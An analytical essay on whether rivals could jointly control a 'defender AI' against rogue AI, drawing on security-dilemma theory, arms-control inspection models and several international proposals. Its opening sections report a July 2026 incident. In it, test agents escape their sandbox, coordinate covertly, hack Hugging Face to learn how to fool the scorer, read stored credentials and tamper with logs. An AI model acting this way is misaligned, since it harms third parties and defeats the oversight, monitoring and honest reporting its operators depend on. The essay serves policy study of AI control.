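# Joint or international control of defender AI as a way to reduce suspicion between rivals

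## Why would a rival fear a defender AI, and how might sharing it help?

Proposals for joint control of defender AI start from the worry that powerful AI systems may escape the people responsible for them and do serious harm before human staff can respond. The usual proposed remedy is a defender AI, another system that finds the runaway and stops it. Rivals of a state or company that owned such a system would have reason to fear it, because software that can shut down a runaway AI can probably shut down much else. Advocates of joint control want several states or companies to run the system together, so that none of them can use it alone. The idea has precedents in the nuclear age. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and in the 1980s President Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union.

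A rogue AI is one that acts harmfully outside the control of any responsible operator, whether by accident or because someone made it so. A defender AI is meant to detect, contain or disable rogue AI. Under joint control, no single member can use or change the defender AI without the consent that the rules require from others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 gives a fair idea of what a defender AI would face. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents (models that act on computers without a person guiding each step) can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had used an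 OpenAI file-sharing system as a message board to trade advice on the test and on how to break out. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the episode, identified about 1,200 agents that sent some 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended and noted that the models were running without the safeguards of its public products.

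The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, a figure reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They estimated that the agents were active inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. The investigators believed that the agents were trying to get the test's reference solutions, but METR and Redwood, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

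OpenAI did not know about this at the time. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July, about a week after the attack, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. The agents had meanwhile put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their actions.

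To stop this attack, a defender would have had to notice the intrusion on Hugging Face's servers, trace it back through the outside machine the agents launched it from, and reach the test environment of a company that did not know it was the source. It would then have had to stop the agents there, because removing them only from Hugging Face's machines could have left hundreds of others free to return. The defender would have needed access to the victim's network to notice the intrusion and to the operator's network to stop it. Both companies in the July attack were American, but next time the operator may be in a country on bad terms with the victim's.

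A defender AI would also have to act without waiting for people. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these allegations, and the 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, as Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

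Security planners normally rely on deterrence, the threat of punishment, which may not work here. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that existing doctrine deals with states and groups of people. They argue that a powerful rogue AI would have different motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten. They are concerned with a future system far more capable than the July agents. If they are right, somebody has to be able to find such a system and switch it off.

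### Why the defender looks like a weapon

Incident responders and attackers can be hard to tell apart because both study malicious code, work out which flaws let it in, and look for machines where the same flaws remain open. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an AI system drove from end to end, and that the company detected and analysed largely with AI of its own. Its security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's built-in safeguards blocked the work. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", a remark that Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) picked up, and it switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

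To stop July's runaway test agent, a defender AI would have needed to enter machines without their owners' permission, recognise a hostile program and disable it, quickly and across borders. Very little about such a system would have to change for it to attack a rival's air-defence software or payment system instead. The rival cannot see the list of targets from outside, and it does not decide what counts as rogue. The owner might put the rival's own military AI in that category. Software also changes quickly, so even a rival that had somehow satisfied itself about this month's version would know little about next month's.

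Political scientists call the general pattern a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make another side less safe, so both arm. The standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), contrasts states with householders. Someone who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy big enough for that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other states had to take that threat into account whatever the British intended.

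A state's peaceful intentions reassure its rivals less than it expects. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be tomorrow. A state that knows its own motives are peaceful also tends to assume that everyone else knows it, so it takes any objection as a sign of guilt. Jervis's example is US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that a nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it had something on its conscience. The owner of a defender AI might similarly say that only those planning to release rogue AI need worry.

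Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Diplomats between the world wars argued at length over the second point. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless, since the answer depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. Jervis is more optimistic, and counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of one's territory without being able to enter the enemy's. Fortresses come close to that. By this test, a defender AI that only patrols its owner's network and removes intruders is something like a fort, but one that pursues agents to their source is not, because it works by entering other people's networks.

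Where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive from defensive postures, Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous" because states that only want to keep what they have will buy the same arms as aggressors and be as tempted to strike first. If defence has the advantage, the dilemma is milder but remains. It is unsettled which of these cases fits AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who warn that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them design new biological weapons, or that it might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missiles. It also cites James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. The paper itself argues that even unjustified fears can make states quick to attack. AI is harder to count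 than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

A defender AI could alarm a rival even if it never left its owner's network. Rendall and colleagues' list of fears includes a leak-proof missile defence, which would cancel the other side's nuclear deterrent without attacking anyone. Jervis argued more generally that when others cannot hurt a state, they have little leverage over its behaviour. A country whose networks no hostile AI could penetrate would have less to lose from releasing hostile AI of its own. A credible promise to use the defender only at home would therefore remove only part of the fear.

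### Six things that rivals might share

Talk of "sharing" a defender AI covers very different bargains. The table sorts them by what changes hands.

| What the parties share | What the rival gets | What the builder can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Notice that an incident has happened | Build, change and use the defender as it likes |
| Data | Logs, samples of hostile code, signs by which to recognise the same agents | The same |
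| Technology | The design, the software or the benefits of the defence | Command its own copy, improve it and keep the improvements |
| Inspection | A view of the system, its tests and the record of its use | Act first and explain later |
| Command | A say over each use and each change | Seize the machines, if they stand on its soil |
| Ownership | Part-title to the system, its buildings and its staff | Anything the rules on command leave open |

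Warnings are the most modest thing rivals could share, and the only one on which Washington and Beijing have begun to act. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, reported that the two governments agreed around their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents, while President Trump made clear that he did not want to share the American lead in the technology. Rivals could also share data without sharing the technology itself, including the defender's code. OpenAI, for example, gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts.

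Technology sharing means giving a rival the design, software or benefits of a defence that one side still builds and commands. With AI, the most complete form would be handing over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them has the model. The recipient would still need compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI, and a large gap in compute could leave two sides with the same weights but very unequal defenders. The copies also become different as each side continues to develop its own.

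Inspection is one method of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can report abuse but cannot prevent it. Shared command lets the parties prevent it, typically through a threshold rule that requires at least k of m keyholders to approve an action. Joint control, as defined above, extends shared command to changes in the system as well as its use. This matters because a member who could secretly retrain the defender could then use it without the others' approval.

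Shared ownership of a defender AI is not necessarily the strongest arrangement, because one member may still have physical control. For example, ten governments could each own a tenth of a company whose only data centre is in one of their countries, under the control of that country's police. Conversely, one state could own a defender that it cannot operate without keys held by others. Both arrangements risk breakout, in which a member seizes the shared facilities or withdraws from the arrangement to use the technology alone. Breakout time is how long the other members have to respond.

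### How sharing is supposed to calm a rival

Jervis treats cooperation between wary states as a game in which each must choose without being sure what the other will do. A state is more willing to cooperate when it expects the other to cooperate, when cooperation brings greater benefits, when betrayal would harm it less, and when the other would gain less by betraying it. Sharing a defender AI could ease a rival's fears in four ways that fit this scheme fairly well.

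Sharing a defender AI might let the rival see what the system does. If the rival's officials can read the logs and examine the code, they no longer have to assume the worst for lack of information. Jervis thinks inspection can ease the security dilemma a good deal when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. He adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that intentions won't change later, though it relieves immediate worry and gives some warning of trouble.

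A rival might hold a veto over how a shared defender AI is used. It would then be reassured without having to guess the other side's intentions, because the other side could not use the shared system against it without its agreement. But the rival could also block a use that everyone else thinks urgent, such as shutting down a rogue system running in the rival's own data centres. A threshold rule that lets a majority override one objector would prevent this, but it would also remove the reassurance, since the objector may be the target.

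Sharing a defender AI might bring the rival under its protection. If the system guards hospitals in both Beijing and Boston, both governments have a reason to keep it running, and a member that leaves loses that protection. This works only if the rival fears rogue AI about as much as it fears the other members, and if the protection is real. A member that suspects the defender guards it less well than the others will value that protection less.

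A rival that shares control of a defender AI might also keep a comparable system if the deal collapsed. It would then have less at stake than a rival that would be left with nothing, which has to worry from the first day about how the arrangement will end. Jervis gives a precedent for deliberately strengthening an adversary in this way. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened sites, because a rival that does not fear a disabling strike has less reason to shoot early. Jervis acknowledges that a better-protected rival is also harder to coerce and may misbehave as a result. Giving every member an equal defender AI has the further drawback of putting more copies of a dangerous system in more hands.

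Ways of sharing a defender AI differ in what they give the rival. Sharing warnings and data gives the rival a little protection but no veto over the system's use. Sharing the technology can give the rival protection and a fallback, but doesn't let it see what the builder does with its own copy. Inspection only lets the rival see what the builder is doing. Joint control gives the rival a veto, but whether it also provides protection, a fallback and visibility depends on the details, especially where the weights and machines are.

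### An illustrative calculation

The bargaining is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration and estimate nothing. Suppose a rival can build a counter-system that would fully protect it from the defender. Call the cost of that system C, the loss the rival would suffer if someone turned the defender on it L, and the rival's own estimate of the chance of that happening p. It will build the counter-system if

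p × L > C

Set L at 100 and C at 5. The rival arms whenever p is above 5 ÷ 100, or 5 per cent.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a defender AI were misused against it, and a counter-system costs 5. When one state has sole control, the rival might put the chance of misuse at 20 per cent. Its expected loss is then 20, so it arms. Under joint control it might put the chance at 3 per cent, since misuse would have to get past its own veto, and an expected loss of 3 does not justify spending 5. But if there is also a 4 per cent chance that another member breaks out, seizes the defender and uses it, the expected loss rises to 7 and the rival arms again, even though the voting rules are as good as before. With misuse at 3 per cent, the rival can tolerate a breakout risk of at most 2 per cent.

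A fallback changes that result. Suppose the rival would lose only 40 in a breakout because it would come away with its own defender. Its expected loss is then 3 + (0.04 × 40), or 4.6, which is less than the 5 it would lose by arming, so it stays out of the race. The break-even breakout loss is 50. Shared protection against rogue AI can also discourage the rival from arming. If the rival would be expelled for building a counter-system, and the protection is worth 3 to it, its total loss from arming rises to 8, so it would not arm even with an expected loss of 7.

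A government might put L at 1,000 if it thought a superior AI could end its independence. With C still at 5, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. An estimate of 3 per cent under joint control, which was comfortably below the earlier threshold, is now six times too high, and it is hard to see what evidence could persuade a suspicious general staff to lower its estimate that far. Because p is the rival's estimate, the builder's sincerity affects it only through what the rival can check.

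Two simplifications make the case for sharing look stronger than it is. First, a real counter-system would probably give imperfect protection, and it would look to everyone else much as the original defender looked to the rival, which would raise the other members' estimates in turn. Second, the inequality gives the rival only two choices, but a rival that cannot afford a counter-system may try to steal the defender, sabotage it or attack before it is finished.

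### When openness is itself a danger

Letting the rival inspect the defender AI might be an easy way to lower its estimate of the threat, but a serious objection is that inspection could also show the rival how to attack the system. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when both would save money by doing so. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can always let the other side in to check. Their explanation is that inspectors learn other things as well, so one who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base.

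In their model one state may arm in secret while the other watches, and the watcher can at any time take some costly step such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state can spend k on a secret programme in any period, and the programme succeeds with probability λ, in which case everybody learns of it. If it has not succeeded, monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. Secret cheating does not pay when

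δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be once armed than under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next period relative to this one. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side. Coe and Vaynman use "transparency requirement" for the lowest τ at which the deal holds. The parties don't need inspectors if spies and satellites can meet this requirement.

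If they cannot, the first state has to open up, and a second condition applies. What the watcher learns must not be so useful that the watcher would rather attack or arm than keep its word. This security requirement limits openness, and a deal is possible only if the limit is at least as high as the minimum openness that the first condition requires. The paper also proves that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response, because perfect monitoring would leave neither side weaker than it would be with no deal.

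The conflict between the two requirements is therefore more severe when the banned item is small, quick to make, possible to hide at many sites or easy to mistake for something civilian, and when other secrets are kept nearby. It is also worse for a closed state whose army runs the relevant buildings than for an open one whose private firms do. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear bombs, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production takes a few large, slow plants, whereas weapons can be made at any of many military bases, and the work can pass for conventional explosives testing. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because ships are big and do not look like civilian objects.

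Their historical cases support this argument. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because its government believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured anybody, and the 2003 war followed. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which their spies could count, but not land and air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each side could watch from outside. Documents from these disputes show officials worrying about exposure, which is better evidence than the absence of treaties alone, though states also had other reasons to refuse. Domestic politics is one, but it can also encourage agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest sometimes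 makes adversaries willing to risk an agreement, in some cases with intrusive checks.

A defender AI looks more like a cyber weapon than a battleship. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and AI is an extreme case because the same chips and often the same model serve both. Inspectors who learned how the defender recognises hostile agents would also learn how to evade it, and if they gained access to the weights, they could take the whole system. Inspectors with wide access might also come across other secrets, similar to those exposed in the July incident. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents then read 956 stored secrets on the company's own internal systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

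The parties could design the shared defender to make the trade-off milder. If it ran in one or two dedicated data centres, with no other military or commercial work on the premises, it would be more like the fissile-material plant, and members could open it to each other without opening much else. This would help them check the shared system, but it would not show whether a member was building a private defender somewhere else, which every other member would want to know. Finding that out would mean inspecting ordinary data centres and software teams, many of them in government hands, where the trade-off is worst.

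Joint control also raises a problem that Coe and Vaynman's inspectors do not, because inspectors leave, while a defender has to monitor its members' networks all the time to catch an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Anyone who can read its reports knows which of those networks are weak, so each member would have to decide how much of its territory to let the shared system monitor. Ministries and armed forces would presumably ask for exemptions, and the defender could not detect a rogue AI that got into an exempt network.

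## What forms of shared defender AI have been proposed?

Most plans for sharing advanced AI between states are about how to build it, and they treat defence against rogue systems as one benefit among several. The clearest exception is *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries whose single mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AI.

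### Bengio's network of defensive laboratories

Bengio argues that regulation has limits because some countries will have weak rules or none, companies and armies under competitive pressure will skimp on safety, and terrorists will ignore the rules. He thinks even a tiny chance of a major catastrophe is unacceptable, so humanity needs a "Plan B". Defenders facing a system that can outthink people will need systems that can do so too. He recognises that a defender AI could also go rogue, because an operator takes unwarranted control of it or because its operators lose control, and that nobody yet knows how to build one that is guaranteed to be safe.

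The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret, because anyone who read about a defence, including a rogue AI with internet access, could look for a way round it. Bengio would also withhold any general advances in AI that the laboratories made. He expects people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, and he wants the defenders to stay ahead of that. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation poorly, because the escaped agents were running on a leading company's models. A network would therefore have to stay ahead of leading companies as well as published research.

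The laboratories in the network would share their progress. Bengio gives two reasons for this besides faster research. First, if one laboratory produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several others at least as capable, whereas a laboratory far ahead of the rest might release something that nobody could stop. Second, if democracy failed in one member country, the others would have comparable AI to counterbalance that country. In a short post announcing the article, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio says that the whole proposal depends on avoiding a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power.

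Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent of them. Bengio rejects the for-profit form because a company whose investors push for market share would not share its discoveries. It would also be tempted to build AI that acts autonomously, which he considers less safe but easier to sell. A state may want military or economic advantage in return for its funding, so he would have democratic governments negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their governance and safety standards, and possibly pool computing power and part of the funding.

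This falls short of joint control, because Bengio's proposal does not require a laboratory to get the others' consent before using its defender. Common rules would bind them all, and if one broke the rules, the others would have systems of similar strength. In the earlier calculation, this balance would mainly lower L, the loss from misuse, whereas a veto would lower p, the chance of misuse.

The ban on seeking dominance also has a gap. It binds the laboratories, but Bengio expects them to work closely with member countries' national security services to deploy what they develop. An outsider worried about misuse would pay more attention to the services than to the laboratories, and Bengio does not explain in his article what would stop a service from adapting a tool after receiving it.

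### What the network offers to countries outside it

Only democracies could join the network. Bengio argues that authoritarian governments lack the checks that catch bad decisions and are likely to put keeping power ahead of the safety of their own people or anyone else's. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that considers a single interpretation of the evidence, and democratic debate to one that weighs all the plausible interpretations. Many people would find this a persuasive reason to keep dangerous systems away from such governments. But the rule excludes China, so the network would spread power among countries that already mostly trust one another.

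To Beijing, the network would look like a group made up mostly of US allies doing secret research on AI meant to outmatch any hostile AI, with their security services helping to deploy it. China would have neither a comparable system nor a seat in the umbrella organisation. The features that protect members from one another therefore do little to ease the rivalry that worries most analysts. They might even make it worse, since several advanced laboratories pooling their results would probably move faster than one.

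Bengio makes some provision for outsiders. The umbrella organisation would coordinate with a globally representative body that sets safety standards for every country, including nondemocratic ones, and he thinks the network should quite likely share some of its safety methods with the whole world. He would also link the organisation to an institution such as the United Nations, to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries at the expense of the Global South. The laboratories would share any safe uses of AI they found in medicine or climate research with universities and industry.

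Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These devices made Soviet weapons safer without making them more destructive. Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. After OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, divided safety research into work that would reduce risk if shared globally, such as methods of evaluating models, and work that would increase it by making AI more capable. He noted that the two overlap. For example, a guardrail that works by predicting harm needs better prediction, which is itself an advance in capability.

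In this 2024 paper, Bengio still wants a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries under multilateral governance, but he gives them a larger task. He now asks what kind of organisation should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across a broad range of mental skills, and the superintelligence that might follow. He cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of a body that governments fund but do not run directly. He does not repeat the restriction to democracies in the passage on the network.

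The paper also gives more weight to treaties. Bengio writes that there is no reliable way to check whether a country is complying with an AI agreement, and that states may refuse to sign one until there is. He hopes that controls built into AI chips, and the small number of companies that can make those chips, will help. He also warns that racing to reach AGI before an adversary could greatly increase the risk of rogue AI. This warning is in tension with a defensive network whose members must stay ahead of everyone else, and he does not say how the network would keep its lead without racing.

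### One body with a monopoly

Other authors would go further, letting a single international body build the most advanced AI and forbidding everyone else to do so. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argue that voluntary commitments from AI companies are inadequate to address the risk of human extinction, and they propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to bring advanced AI under "democratic oversight". Miotti and three other authors followed this paper with *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Rendall and colleagues place both works in the tradition of the Baruch Plan and say that such proposals face some of the same obstacles as international control of atomic energy.

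Rogue AI is one of Miotti and Wasil's main concerns, and a monopoly addresses it by prevention. If only one closely supervised body can train the most powerful systems, there should be fewer places from which one can escape. The body would still need a way to find a hidden project or stop a system that escaped from its own laboratory. A defender AI could do both, but outsiders would have nothing to match it, because the body would be the only organisation in the world with advanced AI.

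Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reach the idea of a monopoly by identifying problems with the alternatives. They think self-regulation below the state level fails when one actor gains enough from harmful conduct to tolerate others' disapproval. National standards are less viable when countries undercut one another. A regime like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who gets a technology and sets norms for its use, has the strongest precedent, but AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Verified limits on development would cover more of the risks, but they argue that the problems of verification may have no technical solution. They also find no clear case of major powers holding back a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

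Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. The monitoring claim fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why inspections fail. When an agreement only limits AI development, inspectors have to establish what a permitted data centre is doing. Under a monopoly, any other training run above a certain size is a violation, whatever its purpose, so inspectors need to establish only that it exists. This advantage depends on advanced AI requiring very large and conspicuous facilities. If better algorithms let people build dangerous systems on modest hardware, monitoring would have to reach into ordinary offices and the advantage would disappear. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which regime is the most feasible.

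The philosopher William MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, lists the features he would want in such a project, in approximate order of importance. Political feasibility comes first. The project should then have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, so that it could slow down or pause for a few months at a critical time, ban especially dangerous uses and keep the model weights secure. Next, no single country should end up controlling superintelligence, which he includes to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. He especially favours a coalition of democratic countries.

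Joint command therefore ranks below the monopoly in MacAskill's list. This order matters to outsiders because a coalition that secured its lead before settling the question of control would frighten them most in the period between the two. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, recognize the problem. According to Forethought's summary of their note on world government, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if progress were fast enough. They want the coalition to adopt explicitly interim arrangements and to give countries outside it major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. But a reassurance is credible only if the outsider can check it or can retaliate when someone breaks it. Retaliating against a coalition with a monopoly on the strongest AI would be much harder, so the credibility of its reassurances would depend almost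 entirely on whether outsiders could check them.

One model for an American-led coalition is Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites during the Cold War. Forethought describes this approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project, and its researchers have looked at membership and voting rules that might make such a coalition viable. The model is attractive because Intelsat's members paid for a service they all used, and a shared defender AI could be presented in the same way, with each member paying for protection. The comparison is weaker when it comes to fear, because a defender AI might be able to break into its members' computers and a communications satellite cannot.

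MacAskill also argues, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, that earlier proposals, including his own, neglected the choice of which abilities to develop first. He thinks an international project should speed up helpful abilities and delay dangerous ones, such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world. A defender AI is hard to place in this scheme. It would protect people, but to catch agents like those of July 2026 it would have to act on its own across many networks, which brings it close to the kind of system he wants to delay. MacAskill describes these notes as work in progress on a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue.

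MacAskill's *Idea* (2026) also proposes a convention that would begin once a panel of experts confirmed that AI progress had crossed a threshold defined by technical benchmarks. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for a month at that point and call the convention. Besides misaligned AI, the agenda would cover new weapons, democracy in countries with automated armies and police, claims to resources in space, and the treatment of AI systems that might be able to feel. The convention could set up a jointly controlled defender, but a month is a short time to agree on which parties would control it.

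### A partnership led by the United States

Bengio would exclude America's rivals for the sake of democratic control, while Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would exclude them because he expects them to steal the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading companies to train the most advanced models. The members might include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, with firms such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could need a five-gigawatt data centre and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, too much for almost any company to pay alone.

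Belfield expects the American government to remain the primary decision-maker, while the other members would be notified or consulted and could always leave. He considers decisions by consensus, majority vote or votes weighted by contribution, but thinks all three risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get limited access in return. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

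He argues that inviting an adversary to join would carry "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft", and he sees a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable. CERN and the International Space Station could include rivals because their work had little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal. The worry about espionage draws on the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who became perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.

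Belfield still thinks that the partnership would frighten China less than a purely American project. A president planning a surprise attack would first have to win over allies and companies, which would be hard to keep secret. A joint project also produces paperwork, such as risk assessments before a training run and test results before release, and the members could show edited versions to outsiders. As the shared investment grew, each member would be less likely to be able to afford a secret project of the same size. He imagines the partnership eventually becoming the main place where rivals carry out inspections of the kind used in arms control.

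Allied involvement would reassure a rival only to the extent that the allies could stop American misuse of the system. In the earlier example, with a possible loss of 100 and a counter-system costing 5, a rival that put the chance of misuse at 20 per cent would build the counter-system unless its estimate fell to 5 per cent. The allies would therefore have to prevent at least three out of four attempts. But their chips, scientists and electricity would also make the system stronger than a purely American one. If this doubled the rival's possible loss to 200, the threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent, and the allies would have to prevent seven out of eight attempts. Members that are only consulted, while the machines are in another country, have few ways to prevent misuse. They could leave the partnership or withhold the next generation of chips, but this would hurt the United States only later.

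Countering rogue AI is a by-product of this partnership. Belfield expects it to test its systems thoroughly and face less pressure to cut corners, which should make a loss of control less likely. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding hostile competition. It comes second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements and cover only Western projects, so they don't assess one that includes China.

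### Bringing in China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) imagine merging a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called OpenSeek. They argue that the United States and China cannot just agree to disarm, as the United States and Russia partly did with nuclear weapons in the New START treaty. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it would bring. However, two countries can share an AI model without either having less of it, which is not true of missiles, so the leader could let the other side catch up while losing almost nothing.

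A promise to share would not be believable on its own, because either side could secretly keep a better model and hand over an inferior one. OpenSeek is meant to solve this by being the best laboratory in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it, so each would know that it had access to the frontier. The laboratory would train one base model and make two versions, one adapted to each country's politics and values. The two powers would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since having the best model means little if the other side can run 10,000 times as many copies. Goldstein and Salib see an advantage in researchers from rival countries picking up one another's ideas.

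Belfield wants the West to keep a clear lead, so he sees a leak to China as a loss. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to reach advanced AI at the same time, and they think the same leak would help keep the peace. They disagree partly about how good Chinese spies are, but mostly about whether an American lead is safe for everybody, including the people who would be behind.

OpenSeek's weak point is that it could still allow the secret models Goldstein and Salib want to rule out. Each government could take everything the joint laboratory learned, add some work of its own in a hidden facility and end up slightly ahead. A small lead may not matter in ordinary times, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development. The laboratory would remove much of the reason for a separate programme, but it would not reveal whether one existed. OpenSeek would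 share ownership and technology but give neither government a veto over how the other used its own version, relying instead on parity to prevent abuse.

Goldstein and Salib argue for building AI together, and mention safety from rogue AI as a further benefit. Two countries that are not racing could spend more on keeping their systems under control, and a joint laboratory could monitor new models for danger. Goldstein and Salib recall that Reagan asked Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985 whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. A shared defender AI would be almost exactly this kind of defence against a common invader, but they do not propose one and use the story only to support joint development.

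In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, another plan involving both powers. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure and agree to stop all new training runs, probably by verifying that data centres are only running existing models. The rest of the world follows. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime called Total Research Transparency, in which the leading companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models.

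Plan A deals with breakout more directly than the other proposals do. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique, explains that each side would place its newest computers on territory the other could reach, so a country that abandoned the deal would lose the machines it needed to gain from doing so. One of the plan's mechanisms is called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Plan A also works through a case in which China hides a programme under a hydroelectric dam, and explains why it would probably fail. The summary more cautiously concedes that a pause cannot stop every covert project and that the danger grows the longer the pause lasts.

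Publishing the research would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous breakthrough, or for a government to train a secret loyalty into a model. Members of a shared defender AI would worry about the second risk, that it secretly served whoever built it. But if the defender's methods were public, a rogue AI could study them, which Bengio's secrecy is meant to prevent. A shared defender's methods would need to be open to members and closed to everyone else, and each additional member would make them harder to keep secret.

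Critics of Plan A focus on the politics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the plan is unusually rigorous about things that can be counted, but objects that people must still interpret the evidence. Two suspicious governments could disagree, for instance, about whether an odd reading from a data centre is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project.

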